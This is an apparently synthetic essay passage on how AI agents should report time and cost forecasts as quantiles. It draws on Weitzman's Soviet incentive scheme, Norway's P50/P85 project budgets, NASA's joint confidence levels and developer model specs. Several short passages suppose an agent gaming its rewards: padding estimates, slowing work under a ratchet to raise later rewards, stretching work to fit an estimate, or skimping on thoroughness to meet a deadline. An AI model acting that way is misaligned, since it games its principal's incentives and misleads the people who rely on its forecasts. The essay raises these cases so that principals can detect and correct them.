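The rates must rise from α to β to γ. If α were larger than β, the manager would set a low target and beat it, and if β were larger than γ, the manager would set a target too high to meet and accept the penalty.

To find the best target, consider raising it by one unit. That earns β. If output turns out to be above the target, the manager gives up α for that unit and is β − α better off. If output falls short, the manager pays γ and is γ − β worse off. Let F(t) be the probability that output falls short of *t*. The best target is where the expected gain and loss are equal:

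(β − α) × (1 − F(t)) = (γ − β) × F(t), which gives F(t) = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 5, this is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one quarter. The manager should report the 25th percentile of output, which the factory has a 75% chance of reaching. Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units, the tentative target is 80 and the tentative bonus is 100. The expected bonuses are then:

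| Manager's target | Chance of meeting it | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 120 |
| 90 (25th percentile) | 75% | 125 |
| 100 (median) | 50% | 120 |
| 110 | 25% | 105 |
| 120 | 0% | 80 |

The formula works because it rewards production separately from forecasting. The bonus can be rewritten as a fixed amount plus β for every unit produced, minus a multiple of the pinball loss at level (β − α)/(γ − α). Because the pinball loss is a proper score, the manager minimizes the expected deduction by honestly reporting the quantile at that level. An agent rewarded only for meeting its own estimate has no separate reward for speed.

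Weitzman suggests using the scheme for contracts in which a firm shares the cost of overruns and therefore has a reason to misstate its first estimate. For costs and durations, a low estimate is the ambitious one, so the percentile flips. Rates of 1, 2 and 5 would lead an agent to report the P75 of the migration, 15.0 days, and rates of 1, 2 and 6 would lead it to report the P80.

The rates should match what each outcome is worth to the principal: β for a unit promised in advance, α for an unexpected extra unit, and γ for a unit that fails to arrive. In the server example, promising one day less saves $1,000 (β), an unused reserved day saves nothing (α), and an extra day costs $5,000 (γ). For a duration, the formula then gives (5,000 − 1,000)/(5,000 − 0), or 0.8, the same as the critical ratio. Soviet instructions required only that γ be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. At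 those limits a manager would report the median, but with α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 2, which also comply, the manager would report the 23rd percentile. Weitzman found no sign that the planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

A manager who dislikes risk will choose a more cautious target than the formula gives, so a principal who knows only the rates can work out a limit on the quantile but not its exact value. The quantile also changes if the manager can make up a shortfall with extra work. If that work costs 3 per unit, it is cheaper than the penalty of 5, so the factory will always reach its target. The 5 in the formula then becomes 3, and the manager reports the median of what output would have been without the extra work.

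Weitzman treats this as an advantage, since planners can rely on the target. With an agent it could be dangerous, because the easiest way to make up time may be to do the work less thoroughly.

The manager still gains β for each unit the planners cut from the tentative target, so haggling can move to that earlier stage. The worst form is the ratchet, in which planners base next year's target on this year's output and managers hold back output to keep that target low. Weitzman thought that fixing the rates for five years would weaken the ratchet but not remove it. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse how planners and firms would respond to each other over two periods. According to lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet, but the slides give no data.

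An agent could face a ratchet effect too. If a principal sets the agent's next deadline based on how long its recent tasks took, and the agent's reward depends on beating that deadline, working slowly now would increase its later rewards.

### Working out which quantile a planner reports

A principal can often infer which quantile a planner's private rewards lead it to report, even without seeing those rewards. If the planner always reports the same quantile, the share of outcomes at or below its estimates reveals the level. An agent that finishes 40 of 50 jobs within its estimates is behaving as if it reported a P80. With only 50 jobs, the record is consistent with any true level from about 67% to 89%, a range that excludes the median.

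Elliott and colleagues developed a formal version of this idea in 2005, assuming a forecaster whose level never changes. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, extended it to levels that shift with circumstances. For an estimate *t*, an outcome *x* and a level τ, their method relies on the fact that

(1[x ≤ t] − τ) × w

must average zero for anything *w* that the forecaster knew at the time. Here 1[x ≤ t] is 1 if the outcome stayed within the estimate and 0 otherwise. Setting *w* to 1 gives the simple share of successes. Setting *w* to the estimate itself tests whether long estimates hold as often as short ones. If an agent's two-day estimates hold 95% of the time and its twenty-day estimates 55%, the overall share of 75% describes neither.

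In simulations, Schmidt and colleagues could often detect a wrongly assumed pattern of levels when they included the forecast among the known quantities. When they left the forecast out, their tests did hardly better than chance, even with 1,000 forecasts.

They applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts issued at the end of the previous quarter behaved like a constant 59th percentile, with a standard error of 4 points, so a reader who took them for medians would expect too much growth. For forecasts issued around the middle of that quarter, no constant percentile fitted well. The percentile rose with predicted growth, from about the 46th at zero growth to about the 63rd at 4%.

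The method can't show why a forecaster reports a high quantile. Schmidt and colleagues list several possible reasons for the pattern in the Federal Reserve's forecasts, including the staff's preferences, overreaction to news and underestimating the effect of government policy. They found a similar pattern in a computer model's forecasts of rain in London, which overstated heavy rain. The model had no reputational incentive to overstate rain, although experts had tuned it over many years.

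An AI agent's estimates can be consistently too high without the agent deliberately padding them. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too high on 83% of tasks, so they worked like a P83, but that could be an honest error about its speed. Comparing jobs with different rewards would give better evidence. If a planner's estimates hold 90% of the time once a contract is signed, but only 40% of the time while it is bidding, it is probably responding to the reward. Finish times can also be evidence, because if many jobs end just before their estimates run out, the planner is probably fitting the work to the estimate.

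A principal who finds that a planner consistently pads its estimates can use the record of past errors to remove the padding, as Jørgensen and Sjøberg did for software estimates. But if the planner learns of the correction and is still rewarded the same way, its obvious response is to pad more.

### Norway's two budgets

Norway's government gives different quantiles of the same forecast to different parties. *The State project model* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025), in force since 21 November 2025, covers state projects above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital ones. The agency that carries out a project normally gets a target budget at the P50. Parliament normally approves a total budget at the P85, minus the value of a "reduction list" of cuts the project could make if money ran short. Outside consultants review the estimates before parliament votes.

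The agency is expected to deliver the project for the P50 amount, so it can't treat the whole approved sum as its own. Welde (2025), in *In search of success*, shows the difference between the P50 and the approved sum as a contingency held by the department or agency above the project. If the migration were split the same way, the agent would have 10.0 days and the principal would hold the remaining 8.6 days of the 18.6-day P85.

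Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reports on 111 finished projects whose costs averaged 5% below the approved budget. However, 27% exceeded that budget, compared with the 15% expected for a true P85, and 58% exceeded the agency's target, compared with the 50% expected for a true P50. The budget was therefore in effect a P73 and the target a P42, so both were understated rather than padded.

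With about a hundred projects, chance could explain why 58% exceeded their P50, but 27% over budget is too many for chance if the projects' errors were independent. Part of the excess comes from the budgeting rule, which subtracts the reduction list and so sets the budget below the P85. Mild optimism could explain some of the rest. If errors follow a bell curve, a shift large enough to push 58% of projects over their P50 would push about 20% over their P85. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 94 projects exceeded their P50 targets by 4.4% on average and that the deviations were skewed.

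*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) credits better estimating methods and outside review for limiting cost overruns to about a quarter of 96 projects. The overrun rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Outside review does seem to help, since *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), found that reviewers consistently judged uncertainty to be higher than project teams did. Given how often finished projects have exceeded their budgets, the reviewers were probably closer to the truth.

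Projects have kept to their schedules less well than to their budgets. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) reports that projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their cost and time targets. Volden notes that the median delay was two months and that defence projects raised the average. The current rules set P50 and P85 budgets for cost but require only a description of the uncertainty in the timeline, so nobody has to hold a comparable reserve of time.

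Figures for finished projects also leave out some of the worst overruns, which will make the record look worse once they are included. Among the projects still under way in early 2025, Welde lists a life science building 84% over, a Viking Age museum 41% over and an undersea road tunnel 19% over.

The two budgets apply only once a project is ready for parliament's vote, but much of the understatement seems to happen earlier, when projects are competing to be chosen. Volden likens early appraisals to a sales pitch. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025), in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, cite several studies in which estimates grew by tens of per cent between the choice of a concept and the final decision to invest. Rewards for approval would produce this pattern, but so would honest early estimates that left out work nobody had yet thought of.

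In 2017 the ministry began requiring a formal cost target for this early phase and a log of every change to a project's content or cost. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects planned under these rules and found that the estimates at the end of the phase averaged only 3% above the target. In 12 interviews, people who worked with the rules said the rules had a disciplining effect.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Welde and colleagues had no data on whether projects kept to their targets by giving up benefits. The government also sets the target only after the concept has been chosen and the project is better defined, so an estimate can grow before then without the growth being counted. Welde and colleagues call for research on this earlier growth. A principal who wants to catch understatement by an agent should therefore record the first estimate that influenced the choice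 of plan, even if the agent later replaces it with a better one.

### NASA's joint confidence level

NASA plans for cost and schedule together, using a joint confidence level, which is the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its launch date. A NASA directive required the agency's divisions to plan and budget at a 70% joint level unless the approving official accepted another, and to justify in writing any budget below 70%. Revision F of the agency's project rules later replaced that directive, updating the joint analysis and adding requirements for projects costing more than $1 billion (NASA, 2024).

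A 70% joint level, meaning a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the launch date, is stricter than a P70 for each. If both are set at the same percentile, each would need to be at about the P84 if cost and time were independent, or about the P81 if they were lognormal with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms. A planner therefore can't reach the joint level by padding the budget and promising an early launch, as a planner might when answering to one official for money and another for dates.

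As in Norway, different people hold different reserves. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's largest projects, describes two commitments. A project manager works within a management agreement, which includes some reserves of money and time. NASA's commitment to the outside world is larger, and headquarters may hold the difference and release it when a project needs more. If development costs look likely to exceed the baseline by 15%, or a milestone to slip by six months, NASA must report to Congress. If costs exceed the baseline by more than 30%, Congress must reauthorise the project for work to continue beyond a set period. These thresholds create consequences for understating an estimate, but they come later, when the people who gained from it may have moved on.

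Of NASA's 18 projects in development, only three reported cost overruns in the latest year and two reported delays. Total cost overruns to date had reached nearly $4.7 billion, almost three-quarters of it from the Orion crew capsule. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that overruns were also concentrated in a few projects over a longer period. Most of the 53 major projects that had completed development since 2009 avoided significant overruns, but three accounted for almost half of the total.

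These figures don't show whether 70% of projects met both commitments, so they can't confirm that the joint levels were calibrated. They do show that money went to very large overruns, which a 70% level doesn't measure. A reward based only on meeting the target gives the planner no reason to forecast those overruns.

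## What an agent's planning report should contain

A planning report must let the principal choose a target now and check the forecast later. Half a page is enough for a job like the migration. The report below is for the principal who reserves servers at $1,000 a day and pays $5,000 for each extra day. It assumes the migration has a 5% chance of never working and that costs other than the servers are lognormal, with a median of $20,000 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The logarithms of time and cost have a correlation of 0.5.

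### The report for the migration

| Part | What the agent tells the principal |
|---|---|
| Scope | Move all customer and order records to the new database. Excludes staff training and rewriting the monthly reports. |
| "Done" means | Every record is in the new database, the counts match, a sample of 1,000 records matches the old versions, and new orders go to the new database. |
| Time if it succeeds | P50 10 days, P80 17 days, P95 27 days |
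| Money if it succeeds | P50 $20,000, P80 $30,000, P95 $46,000, excluding the servers |
| Chance of failure | 5%, mainly because the oldest records may be impossible to convert. The old database would stay in use, but you would lose the money spent. |
| Time and money together | 65% chance of finishing within both 17 days and $30,000, or 76% for 20 days and $36,000. Both figures allow for failure. |
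| Suggested target | Reserve the servers for 17 days. On the costs you gave, this is the cheapest choice on average. |
| Limits | The agent will stop and ask you on day 20, or earlier if costs other than the servers reach $36,000. The old database stays usable until the final switch. |
| Main drivers | Damaged records could force the agent to repeat one of the four steps, adding about 2.5 days. Nobody has measured the attachments yet. |
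| Basis | An 8-day estimate, adjusted for the errors in 40 estimates of similar migrations. Of the agent's last 20 jobs, 15 finished within their P80. |
| Next update | End of day 10, or sooner if a step has to be repeated. Day 12 is the last day to extend the server reservation. |

The report should define "done" early because its other figures depend on that definition. Suppose a task has four steps of equal expected length, and the last is checking the data after it is loaded. If the agent treats the task as done when the data is loaded, but the principal does so only when someone has checked it, the forecast will be a quarter too short on average, even if the agent estimates the other three steps well.

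Failure has its own line because the quantiles describe only migrations that succeed, and there would be no P95 if failures were included. The principal also needs to know the consequences of a failure, since losing $20,000 is much less serious than losing the order records.

Listing the main drivers of uncertainty lets the principal correct the agent. Someone in the organisation may know how large the attachments are, or that a colleague repaired the oldest tables last year. A driver is most useful when the report gives its effect in days, because the principal can then see which questions are worth answering.

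The stated basis for the estimates helps the principal judge how far to trust them. If 15 of 20 past jobs finished within the agent's P80 estimates, those estimates could be true P80s, but they could also be P65s. "Based on the agent's judgement, with no record of similar jobs" is an acceptable entry, and it should make the principal more cautious.

The next update is on day 10, when a warning is worth the interruption and the principal can still extend the reservation.

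### Three ways to fit the report to the principal

The agent can ask what errors cost and calculate the target from the answers. For the servers, it needs to ask only two questions: "What do you lose on a day you reserve and don't use?" and "If the job needs a day you didn't reserve, how much more does it cost than reserving it would have?" The second question is about the difference in cost because the formula uses that difference, which is $4,000. A principal asked only for the cost of an extra day would say $5,000.

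Some people can compare two losses without putting a dollar figure on either. The agent can ask them how many unused days they would accept to avoid one late day. If the answer is *n*, the best quantile is n/(n + 1), so answers of 1, 4 and 19 give the P50, P80 and P95.

An agent can give several quantiles without asking the principal any questions, and one report can serve several readers. The retailer's finance team and its warehouse can use different quantiles from the same forecast. P50, P80 and P95 are a good set. In the migration example, a principal whose late day costs between one and 19 times as much as an idle day will pay at most about 10% more than necessary if they choose the best of the three. A principal who loses more from idle days also needs a lower quantile, such as the P20 of 6 days. However, people tend to choose targets too close to the average even after seeing the probabilities.

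The third way is to answer a question about a particular date, such as "How likely is it to take more than 15 days?" The answer is 25% assuming the migration succeeds, and 29% if the agent includes the chance that it fails. The principal almost certainly wants the 29%, because a failed migration also won't be ready by day 15.

This approach suits a fixed deadline, and it is also the best starting point for a principal who can't state any costs. Few people know what a late day would do to their reputation, but many can say whether they could live with a 29% chance of missing a promise. The agent can give the chance of being unfinished after several dates:

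| Date | Chance that the migration is not finished |
|---|---|
| Day 10 | 53% |
| Day 15 | 29% |
| Day 20 | 17% |
| Day 30 | 8% |

If the principal chooses day 20, the agent can work backwards and point out that this choice makes sense if a late day is about seven times as bad as an idle one. A principal who finds that ratio unreasonable can choose another day. This check is an untested suggestion. The agent should calculate the probabilities it reports from the same distribution as its quantiles, because a language model asked for each separately might give inconsistent answers.

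### What to do when the principal says nothing

An agent sometimes has to reserve the servers before anyone has answered its questions. The table compares three defaults for this case by how much each raises the principal's expected cost above the lowest achievable.

| Cost of a late day compared with an idle day | Default of P50 | Default of P80 | Default of P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 41% | 247% | 466% |
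| The same | none | 42% | 108% |
| 4 times as much | 35% | none | 11% |
| 9 times as much | 97% | 12% | none |
| 19 times as much | 206% | 50% | 10% |

If being late is at least as bad as being early, the P80 has a smaller worst-case cost than the median or the P90. It adds at most 50% to the cost of the best choice, while the P90 can double that cost and the median can triple it. The P80 is also within about 10% of the best choice whenever a late day costs between two and eight times as much as an idle one.

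OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. When a user's preferences remain unclear, it tells models to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases, and to avoid significant risks that the user has not approved. A P80 default fits these instructions better than a median, unless idle time could be the larger loss, as when the agent books an expensive specialist who may have to wait.

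The most defensible default is to report all three quantiles without choosing a target. An agent that must act before the principal chooses one should use the P80, tell the principal it assumed that being late was worse than being early, and prefer a booking the principal can still change.

### Stating time and cost together

A principal who sees "P80: 17 days" and "P80: $30,000" may well think there is an 80% chance of meeting both, but the chance is only 65% when the possibility of failure is included. The agent should therefore give the chance of meeting both the deadline and the budget whenever it suggests a pair.

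An agent that simulates the plan can estimate the chance of meeting both the time limit and the cost limit by counting the runs that meet both. It can also offer other pairs of limits with the same joint chance, so that the principal can trade time for money.

| Deadline | Budget | Chance of meeting both if it succeeds | Chance allowing for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $20,000 | 33% | 32% |
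| 16.6 days | $30,500 | 69% | 65% |
| 17.5 days | $46,000 | 80% | 76% |
| 20 days | $36,000 | 80% | 76% |
| 27 days | $32,000 | 80% | 76% |

The retailer might choose the 17.5-day deadline and the largest budget because its busy weekend is approaching. The research group would probably prefer to wait 27 days and save $14,000.

If the agent doesn't know how time and cost are related, it can still give a lower limit on the chance of meeting both targets. The chance of missing at least one target is no larger than the sum of the chances of missing each. With P90s of about 22 days and $38,000, the chance of meeting both is at least 80% if the migration succeeds.

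### What AI developers ask of their models

Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model needed a scope agreed with the user before it acted on a task with many steps. The scope covered what the model could do, how much time and money it could spend, and when it had to stop for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the model would stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

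In OpenAI's example, a model planning a business trip to London lists its assumptions before booking anything, including a total budget of $4,000 and a promise to finish the reservations within 24 hours, and asks the user to correct them. This is good practice, but the $4,000 is a spending limit rather than a forecast, so the user still doesn't know how likely it is to be enough.

The difference matters for longer jobs. If the agent used the migration's two medians as limits, it would have to stop and ask in about two migrations out of three. With limits of 20 days and $36,000, it would have to stop in about one out of four. OpenAI warned that too many requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. The agent would ask less often if its limits were based on joint quantiles, and it could put the probabilities in the form's free-text field.

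The same edition told models to clarify, when practical, how the user would trade cost and speed against quality. That is close to asking how bad an error would be, though without calculating it. It also recommended dry runs and backups before irreversible steps, in case the work is cut short. A model that follows this advice can stop on day 20 without leaving the records half moved, and the dry run will improve its forecast.

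In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new edition of its Model Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and another value is strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants. The model should point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what the user will decide as the user's decision. An agent does something very similar when it turns a forecast into a target without telling the user.

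Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now lets users override its rule on controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. In the 2025 edition, that rule covered spending. A principal could therefore tell an agent to skip those questions, which is reasonable for someone who has a hundred small jobs and doesn't want to discuss each one.

Anthropic takes a more general approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which asks Claude models to base their uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. An agent could report too narrow a range and still meet the second requirement if it sincerely believed that range. It would fail the first if it ignored a log of its past misses.

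Askell and colleagues also want Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, which is a good reason to mention the P80 to someone who asked only for "an estimate". They consider it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to placate someone. But they also object to adding unnecessary caveats and to asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. A full planning report for a ten-minute job would probably do both.

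These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way, so a principal should judge an agent's forecasts by how accurate its past forecasts were rather than by its developer's rules.

### Objections

For small jobs, quantiles aren't worth the time it takes to read them. Suppose a job has a median of ten minutes and the same relative spread as the migration, and each late minute costs $1 and each idle minute $0.25. Using the P80 instead of the median would save about $1 on average. If the principal's time is worth $60 an hour, one minute of reading cancels that gain. For the migration, using the P80 instead of the median saves $4,300.

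The quantiles in a report look more exact than they are, which the agent can partly fix by rounding. Reserving 17 days instead of 16.6 adds about $13 to an expected cost of $12,200, and rounding up to 20 days adds about $700, so two significant figures are enough. Rounding doesn't help if the agent has too few records to support a high quantile. An agent with records of only ten past migrations should leave out the P95 and explain why, because nobody could check the number.

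**The range may be too wide to act on.** A principal who hears "between 2 and 47 days" can't sensibly promise anyone a date, but can decide to find out more first. This can be worthwhile even for the narrower forecast in the example. If inspecting the database and copying a sample reduced the log standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected cost of overruns and idle days would fall from $12,200 to about $5,600 on average, even allowing for the median to move up or down, so the inspection would be worth buying at any price below about $6,600. When the range is very wide, the agent should ask for permission to do only the inspection, and then report again.

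The objection that badly calibrated quantiles can mislead people more than a plain guess is harder to answer. If an agent underestimates the spread and reports a P80 of 12.9 days, a principal who trusts that figure has an expected cost of about $13,400. An experienced principal who hears only "10 days" might add 50% out of habit and choose 15 days, which lowers the expected cost to $12,400. The plain guess works better here because the principal still allows for error.

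That advantage depends on the principal having the right habit. Someone who took the "10 days" at face value would have an expected cost of $16,500, so even the bad P80 would be an improvement. The quantiles also leave a record that can expose the error after a few dozen jobs. But the objection is strong enough to change what an agent with no track record should report. That agent should give one estimate, say that it has no basis for exact odds, and perhaps add a rule-of-thumb range from half the estimate to double it. For the migration, that range would be 5 to 20 days and would contain 75% of outcomes.

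### When one labelled number is enough

Sometimes a principal needs only one number rather than several quantiles, but that number should always have a label. For a short job that is easy to repeat, "about 17 minutes, and four times out of five it will be quicker" is enough. A principal who has already given the agent a cost ratio for routine work needs only the resulting quantile for each job, and one with a fixed deadline needs only the chance of meeting it.

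A firm budgeting for fifty migrations can rely on the mean alone only if it can move money from the quick migrations to the slow ones. Otherwise it needs a quantile for each migration.
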